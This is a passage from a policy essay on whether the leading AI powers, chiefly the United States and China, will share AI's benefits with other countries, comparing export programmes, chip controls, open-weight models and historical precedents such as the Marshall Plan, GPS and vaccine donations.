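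Supporters defend the programme mostly for its benefits to the United States. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that exports will create American jobs and spread American standards, provided that strict rules keep chips and cloud services from adversaries. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, similarly argues that the United States is the world's supplier of advanced compute and should export it, except to China.

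A seller's self-interest can still help the buyer. Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* identifies three American motives: lasting revenue, keeping Chinese exporters out, and improving American products through wider use. All three require customers to stay. A country that received a useless system could build its own or switch to a Chinese supplier, so the United States has a reason to sell it something good. This argument is persuasive for the first sale but weaker later on, because Leicht also says America needs to create lasting "path dependence", and a customer that can't easily leave has less power to demand good service.

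Many governments already worry about this. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Honduras cited "national ownership" when it launched its own AI platform, and that Britain's AI minister wants enough "strategic leverage" to be sure of access. CNAS recommends that the programme offer such countries a minimum degree of control over what they buy, because they might otherwise turn to more accommodating suppliers.

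### Pax Silica and the National SI Center

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the UAE and India followed early in 2026. Members promise to work together on investment and protecting sensitive technology, and to reduce their dependence on suppliers that could put pressure on them, chiefly China. The declaration is not binding and includes no fixed funding.

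The United States has since enlarged the partnership, Combs reported in June in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In August the State Department began a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Most members have something the United States needs, such as chip factories, engineers or money to invest. The poorest countries have little to offer except minerals, and the partnership does not claim to be for them.

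The National SI Center, in San Francisco, is an export office. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* describes it as the main gateway for American AI companies that want the government's help to sell abroad. Its staff work with US trade officers around the world to introduce companies to "trusted foreign buyers". The centre also received the applications for the exports programme, and *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) reports that it helps companies find customers within the US government. American taxpayers pay for the centre, American companies use it, and foreign buyers benefit if it leads them to a product they want. It does not offer other countries compute, grants or training.

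### New limits for Brazil and Southeast Asia

The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on the same day it named the 33 consortia. China had been avoiding the ban by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is under investigation over whether it diverted chips to China.

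The new rule requires a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies. It also requires a licence for any sale of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which together have about 600 million people. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies have 90 days to get licences for sales that were already under way.

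The government had a real problem to solve, because a ban on selling chips to China achieves little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in Malaysia. But the rule favours American-owned companies in the five countries, which can still bring in chips without a licence as long as the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian company has to apply for a licence to bring in chips for its own data centre, though it could rent compute from an American company's data centre in Brazil. Brazilians would have access to AI either way, but the rule would make them depend more on American companies. Singapore had joined Pax Silica less than a year earlier.

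### What China offers

China's best-known contribution is its open-weight models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones of the time, under a licence that let anyone change it and sell the result. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models on similar terms. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Google's models come second, with 83,000 derivatives.

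Munga argues that the United States is racing to build the most advanced model, while China is doing better at getting its models used. The leading American companies mostly keep their models on their own servers and charge for each use. An African developer can download a Chinese model, adapt it to a local language and run it without paying the Chinese company anything.

Munga does not think this shows any loyalty to China. A developer in Uganda built Sunflower, a multilingual model, on Qwen but switched to Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, but they need less compute to run and can fit on phones. They can also handle speech, which matters where many people can't read well. If American companies offered more models like these, African developers would probably use them.

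Open weights also suit Chinese companies. American controls have left them short of chips, so they would struggle to serve the whole world from their own data centres, but developers who download a model supply their own computing power. A popular free model also brings a company attention and customers for its paid services. Models trained to comply with Chinese censorship law may avoid or distort subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings, although developers can retrain them. Chinese companies also keep some models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

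The Chinese government has concentrated on training and diplomacy. In September 2024 it promised to hold ten AI courses and workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. Chinese companies also sell telecoms networks, data centres and cloud services abroad as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, often with Chinese state loans. But they have few AI chips to spare. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year, most of them for use in China.

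In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, and said that AI should not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organization could help poorer countries with skills and standards. It would also give China a leading role in writing the rules and offer a contrast with American export controls. Like the United States, China has good reasons of its own to offer help, but developers who have downloaded a Chinese model can keep it even if China's policy changes.

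### Access to the strongest models

Companies have held back some of their most capable models for safety reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools.

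The launch partners it named, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were American. Their software runs all over the world, so people everywhere gained some protection. But a bank in Nairobi that had written its own software would have needed access to the model to get the same check. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests AI systems for the British government, did get access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

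In June the US government began to decide who could use such models. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department acted after reports that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

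Two weeks later the department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. At the end of June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 too, and customers around the world got it back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026).

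As Mayer Brown accepts, the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department grounds to fear misuse by foreign military intelligence. But the firm could find no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner in every country. Nationality is also a crude test of who can be trusted with a hacking tool, since a Canadian hospital would need a licence and an American criminal would not.

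The controls lasted less than three weeks, but foreign customers learned that they could lose access overnight to a service they relied on, through no fault of their own. When the government began to restore access to the strongest model, it started with American organisations.

### Money and the United Nations

No government has given other countries a share of its AI companies' profits, or of the tax on them. The 25% charge on H200 sales to China raises money for the United States. The American government has supported some smaller schemes. In September 2024, the State Department and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, pledged more than $100 million to help developing countries with compute, skills and local data. Without adjusting for inflation, the Marshall Plan spent that much in less than two weeks on average.

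The United States and China have both supported wider sharing in principle. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping countries build their AI skills, and each country co-sponsored the other's. Both resolutions call for closing the gap between rich and poor countries, but neither is binding.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year, starting in Geneva in July 2026. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. These bodies could help poorer countries understand AI and be heard, but they have no chips or models to distribute. Secretary-General António Guterres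 has had to ask for voluntary contributions to pay for a separate AI fund.

### The two leaders on the six measures

Neither the United States nor China has yet given other countries much that its own people were short of. Americans lose almost nothing when Nigerians use the same free chatbot, and a Chinese company can let a million people download a model as easily as one person. Advanced chips are scarcer, and the United States has mostly sold them to countries that could pay and that it either trusted or hoped to keep from moving closer to China.

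| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| How much | Free or cheap use of many models; some open-weight models; 33 export packages on offer; no share of profits | Many open-weight models, including some of the best; training courses; few chips |
| To whom | Most countries for ordinary models; allies and rich partners for large numbers of chips | Anyone who can run the models; developing countries for training |
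| On what terms | Buyers pay for chips and export packages, follow security rules and accept limits on Chinese involvement | Few conditions on open models, but users need their own or rented compute; normal payment for most infrastructure |
| How soon | Often at once for ordinary models; later, and to American organisations first, for some of the strongest | As soon as companies publish the weights, usually some months behind the best American models |
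| At what cost to the giver | Very little public money; some risk of helping competitors | Little public money; companies give up licence fees |
| For how long | Four years so far, with several sudden changes to the rules | About three years so far; companies can close future models but can't recall those already downloaded |

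## What the historical cases can and cannot predict about AI

The leading countries in AI have so far shared mostly what they lose little by sharing. A country with a much bigger lead might act differently. People draw opposite forecasts from the same history.

| Case | How much | To whom | On what terms | How soon | Cost to the giver | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan | $13.3 billion | 16 countries, almost all in Western and southern Europe | Economic reforms; limits on trade with the Soviet bloc | Ten months from speech to law | About 1.3% of GDP a year | Four years |
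| Civilian nuclear technology | More than 2,000 agreements by 2000 | Mainly suppliers' allies, fellow democracies and enemies' enemies | Peaceful use, later much wider inspections | First research reactor agreement ten years after the war | Little money; a contribution to India's bomb | Seventy years, with interruptions |
| Intelsat | Joint ownership of a satellite network | 139 member countries by 1996 | Members paid according to use; American control at first | Worldwide coverage within five years | Small, and it earned a return | 37 years, until privatisation |
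| GPS | A free signal | Anyone with a receiver | None, but the US can block it in a region | From 1995, with full accuracy in 2000 | Almost nothing | Over thirty years so far |
| PEPFAR | More than $110 billion by 2023 | Mainly African countries | Rules on prevention work | Seven years after effective drugs | Recently about 0.025% of GDP a year | Over twenty years, with cuts since 2025 |
| Flu vaccine, 2009 | 78 million doses | 77 countries | Free, after talks on liability | Three months after Americans | Mostly surplus doses | One pandemic |
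| COVID-19 vaccine from the US | Nearly 700 million doses and at least $2 billion | Mostly poorer countries | Free, but mainly one company's vaccine | Large donations only after all American adults could get a dose | About 0.02% of GDP for the first $5.5 billion | About two years |

### The hopeful argument

People who expect an AI leader to share its gains rely on four claims:

1. Leading powers have shared widely before.
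2. Their motives would also move an AI leader.
3. AI's gains are as easy to share as earlier ones.
4. The sharing would last.

Leading powers have shared widely, but seldom at much cost. The Marshall Plan was the expensive exception, and it went to only 16 countries. PEPFAR comes closest to being both broad and costly, though it took a far smaller share of GDP than the Marshall Plan. The table also leaves out refusals to share, such as the American campaign against cheap HIV drugs in the late 1990s.

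### Would a leader without a rival still share?

The United States paid for Europe's recovery to contain the Soviet Union, keep its export markets and relieve hardship. A country that won the kind of lead Amodei wants might have no serious rival to contain.

The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1946 it presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international organisation control of uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. According to research cited in Sophia Hatz's review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. Congress also passed its nuclear secrecy law in 1946, and the United States began exporting reactors only after it had lost its monopoly. One case can't show that losing the monopoly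 caused the change, but this one gives little support to the idea that a leader is most generous when it is most secure.

A shared danger can lead a country to help even a rival. Jeffrey Ding, who studies technology and international politics, describes how the United States shared complex nuclear safety and security technology with Russia from 1994 to 2007. An accident with a Russian warhead would have endangered Americans too. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States also gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. A country leading in AI would have similar reasons to share defences against cyberattacks or engineered viruses, because these could spread to its own people. Those reasons would not lead it to share income.

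The export motive for sharing might weaken. If a leading country could make almost anything domestically with AI and robots, it would have less need for foreign buyers or workers.

Economists reasonably reply that even a country that makes everything more cheaply than others can gain from trade. While compute is scarce, a leader does best to use it for the most valuable work and buy other things abroad. It would also need minerals and, unless it had built enough of its own, foreign chip factories. A June 2026 workshop held by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment started from the premise that emerging economies and middle powers are becoming crucial partners, customers and suppliers in AI. For now, then, trade gives a leader a reason to court Taiwan or a country with large copper deposits, but little reason to help a poor country that has nothing it wants.

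Some critics doubt that American motives are benevolent. In February 2026 the newsletter Nonzero argued that people should judge a would-be AI hegemon by its conduct abroad, and listed American attacks that it considers illegal, including those on Iran and Venezuela. Such attacks are a fair reason not to trust in a country's good character, but they are a poor guide to whether it will share. In 2003, for example, George W. Bush both invaded Iraq and launched PEPFAR, the American program to fight AIDS abroad.

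### What 1% of American output would buy

Great wealth should make generosity easier. US GDP is now roughly $32 trillion a year, so 1% would be $320 billion, or about $40 for each of the 7.9 billion people who live outside the United States.

The Marshall Plan gave its recipients more, both per person and relative to their income. They had about 270 million people, so $13.3 billion over four years was about $12 per person a year, or roughly $160 in today's prices. The aid equaled about 2.5% of their national income, whereas $320 billion is less than 0.4% of what the rest of the world produces now. The American economy is much larger than it was in 1948, but a gift to everyone abroad would have to reach 29 times as many people.

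The money would do much more if it went only to the poorest people. One person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. Dividing the whole $320 billion among those 830 million people would give each about $385 a year, or just over $1 a day, which would raise the income of someone living on $2 a day by about half.

If growth were very fast, sharing 1% of the US economy would hardly be a painful sacrifice. After ten years of 30% annual growth, the economy would be almost 14 times as large. One per cent of it would then give everyone abroad about $560 a year, and Americans would keep the other 99%.

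Countries have not become more generous as they have grown richer. Real income per American has more than quadrupled since the Marshall Plan, while US foreign aid has fallen from over 1% of national income to about 0.24% in 2023. Voters weigh aid against other things they want, and those wants have grown along with incomes, so greater wealth makes aid more affordable without giving voters a reason to support it.

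### Copying a model and running it

A trained AI model is a computer file, so a leading power could give a copy to every country for almost nothing. In this respect AI resembles GPS. Running the model is more like carrying telephone calls by satellite, because each user takes up capacity.

If a country gave 10 million pupils an hour a day with an AI tutor, with sessions spread over ten hours, about 1 million pupils would be using it at any moment. If one chip could handle 100 pupils at once, the country would need 10,000 chips. At $25,000 each, they would cost $250 million, before electricity and buildings. A free model would save the country the cost of training one, but someone would still have to pay for the chips.

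Other countries could use some of AI's gains without AI chips. A leading country could use its own computers to design a malaria vaccine or a better crop and publish the result. Other countries could then produce it themselves, as they did with HIV drugs once patents no longer prevented this. These gains might be easier to share than anything in the Marshall Plan.

Private ownership makes the comparison harder. The American government owned the nuclear technology it released in the 1950s and could buy Marshall Plan goods on the open market. AI companies own most of the leading models, so a government that wants to give them away must pay, tax or compel the owners. But companies want customers everywhere and may spread a product faster than any aid programme would. Dennis and colleagues note that OpenAI also promises "broadly distributed benefits" in its charter. A company can give away a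 valuable design, as Volvo did with its seat belt, but Volvo could still make money from cars, and a company whose only product was its model would be giving up much more.

### Would the sharing last?

In the historical cases, sharing lasted longest when it earned the giver money or cost it nothing, as with reactor sales and GPS. The Marshall Plan ended after four years, and a change of president disrupted PEPFAR.

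Short programmes can have lasting effects, as the Marshall Plan's training of Italian managers shows. If an AI leader shared knowledge or open-weight models even briefly, the benefits could continue after it lost interest.

Dennis and colleagues warn that AI which replaces workers could destroy the advantage many poorer countries have in labour-intensive industries. A country that lost its clothing factories and call centres to foreign AI would need new income year after year. A four-year programme like the Marshall Plan could help it retrain workers if there were other jobs. Otherwise, the country would depend on a permanent transfer from abroad, which no leading power has ever made on that scale.

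### The doubtful argument

Doubters expect leading powers to keep AI's gains for themselves. They reason that governments kept vaccines for their own people in 2021 while doses were scarce, and that AI's gains will be scarce or dangerous.

The claim about 2021 is mostly right, though the European Union exported vaccine throughout the shortage. The best objection is that the shortage was brief. The delay did terrible harm, but within about a year rich countries had more vaccine than they could use, and they did not keep it permanently.

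The effect of a similar delay with AI would depend on what people use it for. A clinic in Malawi that gets a good diagnostic model two years late can still use it to diagnose patients from then on. A Malawian software company that is always two years behind its American competitors may never win a customer. Late sharing could therefore improve people's lives a great deal without helping their countries catch up.

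It is less certain that AI's gains will be scarce. The most capable models need many chips, and leaders may want all of them. But the price of any given level of ability has been falling very quickly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no ingredient that governments can control as tightly as enriched uranium. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, rivals can learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of weaker chips. If so, a leader could keep its best systems to itself for a while, but it would struggle to stop others from getting systems as good as the ones it had a year earlier.

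Danger may be a more lasting obstacle. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also help someone attack the hospital. Nuclear suppliers could export reactors and keep enrichment plants at home, but a general-purpose model is harder to divide this way. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study a version of the problem with two countries that each split their resources between weapons and ordinary goods. Dual-use technology can make the poorer country more productive, but the richer one has to consider that some of the gain may go into arms.

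AI Frontiers points out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A leading country could therefore share older or narrower models without handing over anything comparable to a nuclear weapon. But it would also have no obvious place to set a limit on exports, and cautious officials could always argue that one more export would help a competitor.

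Even if AI's gains are scarce and dangerous, leading powers might still share them. They could sell scarce chips to countries that can pay, as the United States already does. They could let foreigners use a dangerous model through a monitored service without giving them the model. Users would get most of the benefit, and the leading power could cut them off at any time. The argument that leading powers won't share is therefore stronger as a prediction of who will control AI than of who will be able to use it.

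### Sharing knowledge to stop a race

Danger can even be a reason to share, if sharing persuades a competitor to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, by the political scientists Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, analyses a mathematical model of two rivals, a leader and a laggard. Each would gain by deploying a new technology, but everyone would bear the risk. The laggard can agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries.

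Neither side has to trust the other, because the laggard can go back to racing if the leader stops sharing, and the leader can stop sharing if it catches the laggard cheating. Stafford and Trager find that the pact can work even if each side's monitoring is imperfect.

The pact can also work where a simple payment would fail. A laggard that gave up racing in exchange for a promise of money might fall so far behind that the leader could safely stop paying. Under the pact, the laggard keeps its ability to race, which gives the leader a reason to honor the deal.

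When the prize for winning is large, the leader and the laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A much simpler example with invented numbers shows why this might be. Suppose winning is worth $1 trillion. Sharing the leader's discoveries would be worth $400 billion to the laggard and would cost the leader $100 billion in lost advantage.

| Laggard's chance of winning a race | What racing is worth to the laggard | What a race would cost the leader | Result |
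|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 billion | $50 billion | The leader would rather stop sharing, so its promise is worthless |
| 30% | $300 billion | $300 billion | Both do better by keeping the pact |
| 48% | $480 billion | $480 billion | The laggard would rather race |

This weakens the hope that a dominant leader would be generous. With a big enough lead, it would have little to fear from breaking its promise, and the laggard would know that. Even if a pact of this kind brought American discoveries to China, it would give the United States no reason to share them with the many countries, such as Chad, that could never join the race.

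Related research suggests that it is hard to determine what size of gap between rivals is safest. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Sharing that narrows the gap could then increase the danger. But in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which offered a way to catch up. If governments behave like those players, leaving a rival far behind is also risky.

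*Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), a theory of deals to stop nuclear weapons programmes, finds the opposite pattern, with a deal most likely when a programme is rudimentary or close to success and less likely in between. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the earlier result concerns the gap between rivals and this one concerns how close a country is to a bomb. But they show how much the answer depends on the situation a researcher chooses to model.

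An agreement may also last only for a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between the United States and China. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. In one example, both countries have reason to keep cooperating voluntarily for just under 19 months. Both countries racing is also a stable outcome in the model, so a deal that would benefit both might never begin.

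### Binding the leader in advance

If a leading country's motives for sharing may fade as its lead grows, other countries have reason to get its promises early. Governments already made a very general promise in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which says that everyone has the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". But no court can make a rich country send a poor one its inventions. More specific proposals need some way to punish a leader that breaks its promises.

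*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI for safety, sharing its benefits broadly, and stopping non-members from undermining the arrangement. Poorer members would help decide what they received, which might be cash, computing capacity or cheaper access to models. These benefits would compensate them for accepting limits on AI.

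Inspectors from an international body and other member states would check that countries followed the rules. A country that broke them could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such checks would work at an acceptable cost, or whether governments would be strict with their own AI projects.

The threat of expulsion would work much better against Kenya than against the United States, which would be the main supplier of what the club offered. America's partners have some leverage. O'Keefe notes that a Taiwanese company makes 90% of advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle hold back supplies if the United States stopped sharing, but both depend on it for their defence, and Taiwan could hardly risk a serious quarrel. Their leverage would also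 shrink as chip production moved to the United States.

Advocates of strategic benefit-sharing want a series of deals in which each side gets something specific. The United States might offer money, monitored use of its best models or military protection. In return, an ally might tighten its controls on dangerous AI, or a competitor might halt a risky project. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

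Such deals could proceed in small steps, so that neither side risked much before the other had delivered. The leader could also put money in escrow, with a third party that would pay it out if the leader broke the agreement. Losing a $100 billion deposit would be a serious penalty today, but it would matter much less to a country whose economy had grown fourteenfold. A leader with overwhelming military power might also ignore the agreement.

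Sharing that can't be reversed would be more convincing, though often riskier for the leader. A country that already has the chips or a copy of the model doesn't have to trust the leader to keep supplying them, but the leader can't take them back if the country misuses them. O'Keefe worries that a country might accept such assets and then leave the club.

The Windfall Clause is a pledge that would bind companies instead of governments. Its profit threshold might be a set fraction of the world's economic output. Suppose a company pledges half of its profits above 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. If it made $500 billion in profit, it would owe nothing. If it made $2 trillion, it would owe $400 billion, more than 1% of current US GDP. Companies might agree now because they would probably never have to pay.

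The pledge might also make AI safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on an earlier model in which companies cut safety to improve their chances of winning a race. In that model, a company with the highest level of "enmity" dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster. Companies that expected a share of a winning rival's profits might mind losing less and take fewer risks.

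Courts could enforce the pledge if a company made it legally binding. But judges and lawmakers in its home country would have the final say, and a government short of money might prefer to tax the profits itself. Shareholders would also press the company to abandon the pledge. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI planned to drop this structure to attract investors, and it removed the cap in October 2025, before it had made any profits.

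All three proposals protect recipients most while the leader still needs something from others, whether chips, investment or restraint. Governments that want such promises should seek them before the lead becomes very large.

### How much can so few cases show?

Nuclear history has strongly influenced these proposals. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. The works cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison argue that AI is a general-purpose technology developed by private companies, that it is harder to detect than nuclear technology, and that experts disagree much more about its risks.

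Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two things differ greatly. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, and help people avoid plans that have failed before. It can also make ambitious ideas seem worth considering, since governments seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology in the 1940s. Even if a nuclear policy would not work for AI, knowing why is useful.

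This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but none of these uses involves predicting how generous a leader will be. The number of works isn't evidence for the analogy either. Hatz included only works that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain and offered insights for AI, and someone who thought the comparison worthless would have had little reason to write one.

Treating nuclear technology as the main precedent may also make withholding AI look more normal than it should. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. A country can do without reactors by burning gas or building solar panels. If AI becomes as widely useful as electricity, withholding it would do far more harm, and other countries would try much harder to get it.

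The larger set of cases is also hard to generalize from, because many things vary at once. Sharing seems to depend on at least five conditions: whether the leader has a rival, whether supplies are short, whether serving an extra user costs much, whether private companies own the technology, and whether voters support sharing. Even if each condition had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. A future AI leader might face a combination that none of the cases covers, such as private ownership, scarce compute and no rival.

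Counting the cases doesn't prove much either. Rich countries kept most of the early vaccine in both 2009 and 2021. If governments in that position were equally likely to share or keep it, they would still have a one in four chance of keeping it both times. The vaccine cases deserve more weight than that calculation gives them, because the reason for keeping doses is clear and applied to very different governments. But the same reason would apply to AI only if sharing it deprived voters of something they urgently needed.

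Almost every case here involves the United States, so it is hard to tell whether the cases show how leading powers behave or only how the United States does. Another leading power might act differently, as China's open-weight models suggest.

Comparing times when the same country shared a technology with times when it held back would help more than adding famous examples of generosity. Ding does this for American nuclear safety technology. The United States shared complex technology with Russia but withheld it from China and Pakistan. Ding concludes that such choices depend on the features of the technology and the process of sharing it, as well as on motives. Hatz explains that sharing complex systems requires engineers from both countries to work closely together, so each side risks revealing secrets. A country leading in AI could sincerely want to help another make its systems safe and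 still decide that doing so would reveal too much.
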